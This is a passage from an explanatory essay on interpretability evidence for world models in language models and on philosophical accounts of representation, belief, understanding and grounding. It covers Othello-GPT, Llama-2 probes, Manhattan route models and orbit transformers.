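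The represented board does not explain every prediction, however, because from about the middle of the game the correct legal moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the endgame predictions, so the model seems to use both the board and simpler circuits.

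*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes could recover board information from a one-layer Othello model, but that the model's choice of moves did not causally depend on that information. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer behaved much like the original eight-layer model.

### One rule or many

Othello-GPT may have learned many separate rules for flipping discs, whereas a programmer would write one rule and apply it to every square and direction. One of the model's rules might apply only when a player has just moved to A4, with an opposing disc on B4 and one of the player's own on C4. It would change B4 to "yours", because the opponent moves next and the flipped disc now belongs to the other player.

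An analysis posted in 2024 argued that the model works roughly this way, using a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes neurons with decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions. It checks these descriptions against features such as the state of each square, which discs have flipped and where the last disc went.

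This argument is about how the model computes the board, and the interventions test whether it uses the result, so the two are compatible. A model can likewise add correctly by combining many simple heuristics. But a model that relies on separate rules has to learn each one from its own examples, so it could handle common patterns well and make mistakes on rare ones.

Chess gives similar but less detailed evidence. Before the Othello work, Toshniwal and colleagues found that models trained on chess moves usually predicted legal ones and appeared to track the board, but the researchers did not examine the models' internals. Karvonen later used probes to argue that a chess model represents the board internally. Each of these models learned only one game, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) notes that most Othello research has used small models such as GPT-2.

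### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of space and time in Llama-2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models names of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of each name. The probes predicted a place's latitude and longitude, or the year a person died. Gurnee and Tegmark called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model".

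They measured accuracy by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. On names they had not seen, the probes for the smallest Llama-2 model, with 7 billion weights, scored 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for year of death. Those for the largest, with 70 billion, scored 0.91 and 0.84.

These scores do not show where the information comes from. Places in the same region share languages, institutions and weather, so texts about them share many words. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz tested how much these associations could explain by running the same kind of probe on static word embeddings. He represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, without processing it through a network. The probes reached an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57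 for year of death, depending on the embedding.

Names of places farther east tend to have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places farther west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Together, these associations roughly indicate where a place is, even though none of the words states a location.

Llama-2 clearly does better than the averaged vectors, mostly because it processes tokens in context. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's input embeddings over all of a name's tokens, R² was only 0.52–0.60, about the same as for static embeddings.

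### Countries, centuries and the right John Smith

A high R² does not require a detailed map. Suppose one country has two towns at latitudes −2 and 2, and another has two at 48 and 52. A predictor that gives every town its country's average, 0 or 50, has squared errors that sum to 16. The squared distances from the overall mean sum to 2,516, so R² is 1 − 16/2,516, or 0.99. But the predictions don't distinguish the northern town in each country from the southern one.

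The real data are similar. A predictor given only each place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, and one given only a person's century of death would score almost exactly 1. Barenholtz therefore also used the correlation r to measure how well each probe ordered items within a country or century.

Another control dealt with ambiguous names, since averaging the vectors for "John" and "Smith" gives the same result for every John Smith. Wikipedia2Vec has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to it and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on items that have such a vector. Where the table gives a pair of numbers, they are for latitude and longitude.

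| Representation | R² for places | r within countries | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
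| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors matched Pythia-2.8B's R² on places, but Llama-2-7B's typical error there was less than a third of the vectors'. On dates, the vectors' R² was statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's. No method ordered people well within a century (r was at most 0.14).

The article vectors have their own advantages over Llama-2. Each is already matched to the right place or person, whereas Llama-2 has to identify it from the name, and the vectors were learned from Wikipedia, the source of the test items. The results show that fixed associations can support this decoding once the identity is known, but not that Llama-2 relies on the same associations.

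The low correlations within countries also understate what Llama-2 contains. A probe that minimises total error gains most by getting the country right, so it may fit finer detail poorly. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the rest. The within-country correlations rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing the part shared with static vectors lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39, so the model has some local geography that the static vectors do not account for.

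But the model does not seem to have a global coordinate system that a linear probe can extend to new regions. When probes were trained on four continents and tested on the fifth, every method did worse than guessing the mean. For dates, probes on Llama-2-7B were slightly accurate on historical periods left out of training (R² = 0.19), while all the static vectors scored below zero.

### Pain and emotion

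The same comparison applies to claims about internal states. Tagliabue and colleagues (2026) reported a "pain direction" in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion weights. It separated sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" from control sentences about fear, sadness and other subjects. They measured the separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control. The models reached 0.91–1.00. Barenholtz found that averaged static vectors reached 0.85–0.88 on the same sentences. Simple keyword methods reached at most 0.73.

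Static vectors also reproduced the overlap between pain and fear, which was large or small depending on how the researchers built the directions. The static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66–0.71, while the language models' directions reportedly separated the two in every case.

The emotion result mentioned earlier comes from 709 stories written by a Qwen model, which was given the same instructions as Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose stories were not public. Averaged word vectors were enough to identify the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories on new topics, against 8% by chance. Using only the vector for each emotion's name, built without any stories, gave the right answer for 28–33%. So even when the writer is forbidden to name the emotion, the stories still contain plenty of related words that a probe can use.

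Static embeddings cannot explain the results of experiments that change a model's behaviour, such as the steering results for emotions or the change in Othello-GPT's moves after a disc was edited in its internal representation of the board. They also cannot test cases where the wording stays almost the same and only a quantity changes, such as the dose of Tylenol. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding does not by itself distinguish a world model from word associations, and does not argue that language models lack world models.

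### Good directions from a bad map

Another way to test for a world model is to check whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, since a model can get nearly every next step right without tracking the state of the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes an illegal move only when that column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

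Their tests look further ahead:

- **Compression:** If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. One sampled continuation that it allows after only one of them counts as a failure.
- **Distinction:** If two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are valid after one but not the other. The recall score is the share of these that the model correctly tells apart.

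They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, following either the shortest routes or random ones. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They also tested the two Othello models from Li and colleagues, whose legal-move rates are in the table.

| Training data | Valid top predictions | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
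| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Random routes | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Tournament Othello | 94.8% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections, and a linear probe recovered its current location 91% of the time. But the model treated equivalent situations differently in most cases.

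Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-route model, adding a false street only when a route required one. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the false streets.

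The compression test is strict, but the failures also had practical effects when the researchers replaced some of the model's chosen turns with other valid ones, as a road closure might. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. At a 10% chance, it fell to 8%. The random-route model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced. The tournament Othello model also did much worse when its moves were replaced, while the random-game model's performance hardly changed.

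The random-route model's much larger training set does not seem to fully explain the difference. A third model trained on 31 million near-shortest routes, about ten times as many as the shortest-route model had, scored only 0.05 for compression. Training data made up only of efficient routes has few examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Random routes and random games cover many more situations, so tracking the full state helps prediction more often.

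The researchers also gave language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle with a single possible answer. But it scored only 0.21 for compression, because it often judged a new statement possible after one set of clues but not after an equivalent set. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about how consistent current models are.

### Orbits without Newton

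Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits would learn Newton's explanation. Their model, which had 109 million weights and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999).

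They then trained it further to predict gravitational force, giving it the true force for only 1% of the points in our solar system. If the model had already organised its knowledge around masses, positions and velocities, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor. In a larger version of the test, they searched for a formula that fitted the predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. The correct law is

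F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original model received its data. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so neighbouring positions started with unrelated vectors. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86), and a model cannot compute gravity without accurate distances.

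They instead trained small transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that errors would not build up. A model given 100 earlier positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A model given only two represented the force better than the dimensions, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

A standard approximation suggests why. If x(t) is the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, then over a short time step Δ,

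x(t + Δ) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δ) + a(t)Δ².

The two latest positions supply the first two terms, and the third is the effect of the force. A model that sees only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the force, while one with a long history can fit an ellipse instead. The model that fit an ellipse also predicted more accurately over long periods, so training did little to favor Newton's method.

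This reply shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian force, but it does not repeat the original test. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and did not check whether representing the force made new tasks easier for their model to learn. The reply also raises the question of which world model to look for. An ellipse is a real property of an orbit that no single observation shows, though it explains less than gravity does.

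Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the other outcomes. Most predictions were poor. The models could almost certainly state Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that the outcomes were forces. All three date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

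### Weighing decoding, intervention and coherence

Decoding is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, but its strength depends on which simpler explanations it rules out. A city's name has associations that point to its location, and a probe could be relying on those. A list of Othello moves has no comparable associations with the board, because the same moves in a different order can leave discs of different colours. Probes also have low accuracy on untrained networks, which makes this simpler explanation even less likely. But the one-layer Othello model shows that a board may play no part in a model's predictions even when a probe can decode it.

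Interventions show that a representation affects a model's output, but they usually test one change at a time. The Othello experiments altered a single square and checked the next move. They did not check whether the altered board stayed consistent over many moves, which is closer to what the compression test measures. The random-game model passed both the intervention and compression tests, so it is the best-supported case of a world model described here.

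Coherence tests can reveal failures that the other methods miss, but they do not locate the cause. A probe could read the current intersection from the random-route model 99% of the time, yet the model failed half the compression tests. The model may therefore represent the intersection correctly and still make mistakes about which streets lead from it. Probing and patching the model on the failed cases could show whether the error is in the represented location or in a later step.

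Vafa and colleagues also tested Othello models by training them on new tasks. They first used small sets of arbitrary labels that depended only on the board. After this training, their transformer often gave different boards the same label, especially when the boards allowed the same next moves. This suggests that it had kept the distinctions needed for its original task but not others. But when they trained it to predict which player had more discs, it was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training on Othello. It had therefore learned something useful about the board beyond which moves were legal, even if it did not use the board as the default basis for every new task.

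Ordinary text is in one respect more like tournament games than random ones, because writers choose what to say and leave many possible situations undescribed. Training text is also far more extensive and varied than any collection of Othello games. A language model may therefore track situations more completely in some subjects than in others, depending on how often the training text requires it to distinguish similar situations.

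## When an internal structure counts as representation or understanding

The Othello model trained on random games has an internal board, and editing that board changes the moves the model predicts. Whether the board represents the game, or shows that the model understands Othello, depends on what "represent" and "understand" require. Some critics say that a model understands language only if its words connect to things in the world. Several philosophers who study interpretability ask instead what a state does inside the model.

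### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers can use them to convey. Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intends by it. Meaning in this sense always involves something outside language, as the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window.

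They illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O manages small talk because its replies only have to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, and A may accept that reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say that O fails here because the task requires mapping words accurately to real things. They argue that more text would not help, because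 people constantly find new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies.

A second example uses the programming language Java, where a program's meaning is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but given no inputs or outputs, and argue that it could not learn to run a program. They concede that some of this code consists of unit tests, which list inputs with expected outputs. These could provide partial grounding, but only if the developer had equipped the learner to recognise and interpret them.

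In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to text that models generate. They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilistic information about how they combine, "but without any reference ...". They add that the text has no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind behind it, and that it seems coherent because readers interpret language as someone's attempt to communicate. Much of their concern is practical, since people may trust fluent text when nobody is accountable for its truth.

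Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, published updates on the phrase in 2026, according to Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*. AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* summarises an interview in which Bender said that the phrase applies to language models rather than all AI, and that she did not mean it as an insult. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also criticises unsupported claims that researchers have achieved general "natural language understanding". She objects to using huge datasets and collections of benchmark tasks as evidence of generality, which is a separate matter from what circuits show.

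### What circuits can and cannot test

The parrot description claims that models recombine sequences without a model of the world, and that nothing connects their words to things. Circuits can test the first claim. A system that only recombined sequences would have no internal state for "spider" that researchers could swap for "ant" to change its answer from 8 legs to 6. It would also have no basis for predicting legal moves on Othello boards that no game can reach. Experiments have found both, which refutes the first claim as a general description of language models, though the claim may still fit some outputs, such as a memorised passage. If the description's phrase "probabilistic information" covers any computation that ends in probabilities, the description fits every language model, and no experiment could count against it.

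The same results weaken the argument that O would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because a finite procedure can handle new inputs. The prediction that O would fail to help with the bear has not held up well either. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!", but today's assistants give usable advice. However, their training often includes images and human ratings as well as text, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could provide some meaning.

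Success at a task cannot settle the claim about reference. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems trained only on separate texts in each language. They write that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on paired translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggest that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could give the same reply about any task a text-only model learns to do.

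Circuits alone cannot settle what an internal structure represents either. Suppose 64 people sat in rows and switched between black and white hats under the rules of Othello. If their moves were recorded with the same 60 tokens used for Othello, the training data could be identical. Training from the same starting weights would then produce the same circuits, and every intervention would give the same result. Nothing inside the network would show whether its "board" represented discs or hats. Any difference in what it represented would have to come from the history of the data or from how people use the output.

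Some sceptics draw conclusions about how language models work without examining their internal mechanisms. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, discuss Murray Shanahan's argument that a language model on its own has no real knowledge, because it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to achieve it. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet it produced humans who track the truth in some domains, because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so improves its predictions.

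The reply shows only that this is possible. People write down many popular falsehoods, and a model lowers its loss by predicting those too. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have nothing worth calling a belief.

### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property of its input:

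- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than a complete definition, and shows how to test each one.

A successful probe is enough for the information criterion. Let Z be whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and let h be the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

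I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before seeing h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If singular and plural are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss cannot, in expectation, be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences therefore means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) treats estimating the mutual information between a model's activations and a linguistic property as the natural aim of probing. But carrying information about a property is an easy criterion to meet, because the original text always carries at least as much of that information as the activations computed from it.

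A probe's ability to decode a property from a model does not show that the model understands it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong version of the assumption behind probing, that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. By that standard, a printed page would represent the grammar of its sentences, since a sufficiently powerful probe could read the grammar from the letters. In the one-layer Othello model, a probe could decode the board, but the decoded information did not affect the model's choice of moves.

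To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers remove that information and check whether the output gets worse. Harding gives an example with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. BERT correctly completes the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us" with "waves" instead of "wave". If it relies on whether each noun is singular or plural, removing that information should bring the probabilities of the two verbs closer together.

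The edit must meet two further conditions. It must hide the information from every plausible probe, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers use it, and it must leave other properties readable. An edit that also scrambled BERT's information about which words depend on which could have the same effect on the verb, and researchers would wrongly conclude that BERT had used the nouns' number. Harding acknowledges that real experiments can only approximate these conditions.

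Researchers test for misrepresentation by correcting a suspected error. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activation until plausible probes classify the word as a noun, without disturbing anything else, should improve BERT's classification of the sentence. This test distinguishes a misrepresentation from a missing representation, because a model with no information about parts of speech would have no such error to correct.

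Harding's criteria apply relative to a task, so the same activations could represent a property in one task but not in another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, and points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success on a particular task. A metro map, for example, badly distorts distances but still helps passengers reach the right station, and correcting the distances would not help them. Failing Harding's correction test therefore does not prove that a model has no representation.

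### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what more a representation needs in order to resemble a belief. They look for a way in which the model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. Economists can measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a model cannot receive the winnings, and it may not care about money anyway. Researchers can look inside it instead. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

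- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" get opposite marks.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading them works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on them, in the way one relies on beliefs, when it produces its output.

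Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and both accounts have a similar requirement that the model use the representation. Herrmann and Levinstein do not list misrepresentation as a separate criterion, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

A probe's accuracy alone cannot show that it has found a model's beliefs, because researchers have to test it on settled facts, where "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 truth probe was over 80% accurate on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy fell to 40–60%, even when the probe's training data included some negated sentences.

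Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's confidence in the two possibilities should add up to 100%. But many things other than belief are coherent in this sense. For example, the statements that are true in a novel may all be consistent with one another.

It is harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and changing its representation from plural to singular should make it predict "is". With a belief, the right output also depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing practical choices, such as whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple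 out into the rain. If pushing the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" made it choose the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had used the belief.

### Judging a truth direction and a game board

The table applies both sets of conditions to the truth directions that Marks and Tegmark studied and to the board in the Othello model trained on random games.

| Condition | Truth direction | Othello board |
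|---|---|---|
| Information, or accuracy | Met for simple factual statements | Met for nearly every square |
| Use | Partly met, with tests on true-or-false verdicts but few other tasks | Met for predicting the next move |
| Possible error | Met in principle, since it can mark a false statement as true | Met, since predictions follow an edited board that no longer matches the game |
| Coherence | Doubtful, because the direction can change when a statement is negated | Largely met, because equivalent game histories nearly always allow the same moves |
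| Uniformity | Doubtful, because the direction can differ even between closely related kinds of statement | Met across positions, but the model knows only one subject |

The case for calling the Othello board a representation is much stronger than the case for a truth direction, partly because Othello is so simple. The Othello model has one task, and researchers know the true board after every move. A truth direction has to work for any statement on any subject, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model might use it.

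Marks and Tegmark's results do not rule out that a model has beliefs but tracks truth separately for different types of statement, as one of their own hypotheses proposes. Herrmann and Levinstein say such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single representation of them. They see uniformity as partly a practical requirement, because a probe for truth is most useful on questions whose answers researchers do not already know. Better methods could let researchers read a scattered representation across subjects, and it would then count as uniform.

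To run Harding's test for misrepresentation, researchers would start with a position that the model represented incorrectly without any intervention, correct the representation and check that the prediction improved. The Othello edits instead make the model's internal board wrong and show that its predictions become wrong for the real game, so they do not quite amount to this test either.

### Grades of understanding

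Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer the most direct argument from circuits to understanding. They start from a view common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They then distinguish three grades:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of one thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures.
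- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that explains them.

The small network that replaced its memorised sums with the clock method is a good example of the third grade. Beckmann and Queloz point out that networks usually become internally simpler during such a change, which is hard to explain if they only accumulate surface statistics.

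Their evidence for the first grade comes partly from the steering experiment in which Claude described itself as the bridge. They conclude that the model actively uses the feature to produce its output. But the researchers had fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, which probably disturbs many other properties, and Harding's test for use would not allow that. Swapping "France" for "China" at ordinary strength changed Claude's answers about capitals, languages and continents, which is better evidence that a model normally uses a concept.

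One objection to this approach is that many narrow heuristics together can imitate an understanding of the underlying rule. Othello-GPT may have separate rules for flipping discs in particular places, and Llama 3 adds using neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. A model like this can do well on most tests without having learned any general principle.

The objection is strongest against claims of principled understanding, which requires a compact rule. It is weaker against claims of the second grade of understanding, because the model still tracks the state of the game if many narrow rules together compute the correct board and later layers use that board to choose a move.

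Beckmann and Queloz accept that heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist, and recommend asking which of them handles a given task. This fits the evidence but makes their account harder to refute, because they could attribute any failure to a heuristic afterwards. A convincing explanation should predict the failures. The work on arithmetic heuristics comes close to doing so, since Llama 3's heuristics gave the correct answer less support on problems the model got wrong.

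Another reply is that human competence has gaps too. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent, yet explaining what people do by what they believe is still useful. So a few inconsistencies do not rule out understanding, but the comparison depends on how large the gaps are. Replacing one turn in a hundred made nearly a third of the shortest-route model's journeys through Manhattan invalid, and a taxi driver who coped that badly with road closures would not seem to know the city.

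### How vectors could refer to the world

None of these grades explains what makes a feature refer to a real bridge rather than to the word "bridge" and the words around it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for the answer in a model's history. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the central one is referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing it stands for. They think some models trained only on text have this connection, but take no position on whether those models understand language.

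Their argument uses the idea that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but evolution kept them because they pump. Training similarly keeps the internal states that improve a model's output. If a state survived because it tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, tracking that bridge is its function, and becoming active for the Brooklyn Bridge is an error. This would also settle the case of the discs and the hats, because two identical networks with different histories can have different functions.

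It is hard to say what training selected the state to track. A base model's loss depends only on the next token, so a state that tracked text about the bridge would lower the loss just as much as one that tracked the bridge itself. Later training on human ratings may favor tracking the bridge itself if raters check the facts, because otherwise they reward answers for sounding true. Harding adds that it is unclear which stages of a model's development count, and whether learning from a prompt is a kind of selection.

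*Meaning and understanding in large language models* raises a different objection. Referential grounding would explain why models succeed, but they might succeed just as well without it, so their success alone doesn't show that they have it.

Others think that reference does not require a special training history. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue on externalist grounds that language models can refer. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the community that uses it. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because other people can tell them apart. So even if O could not recognise a coconut, its word "coconut" might still refer to coconuts. A defender of the octopus argument could answer that the person has learned many other words through contact with things, while O has learned none that way.

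Piantadosi and Hill argue that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. On this view, an internal map represents a region if the relations between its points match those between the real places and the model relies on that match. Models have internal structures that match colours, directions and the order of the months.

But one structure can match several things. Text may show that north is opposite south and that east is a quarter turn clockwise from north. If every direction were rotated a quarter turn, these relations would still hold, so they do not determine which way is north. "The sun rises in the east" rules out the rotated version only for a learner that already knows what "sun" and "rises" refer to. More relations leave fewer possible matches, but they are still relations between words.

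A matching structure would nevertheless make reference much easier to acquire. A learner that already has the right arrangement of directions can work out the other three once it sees which way is north, while a learner without it has to be shown each one. Bender and Koller's argument is compatible with this, because it applies only to systems that never receive a link between words and the things they refer to.
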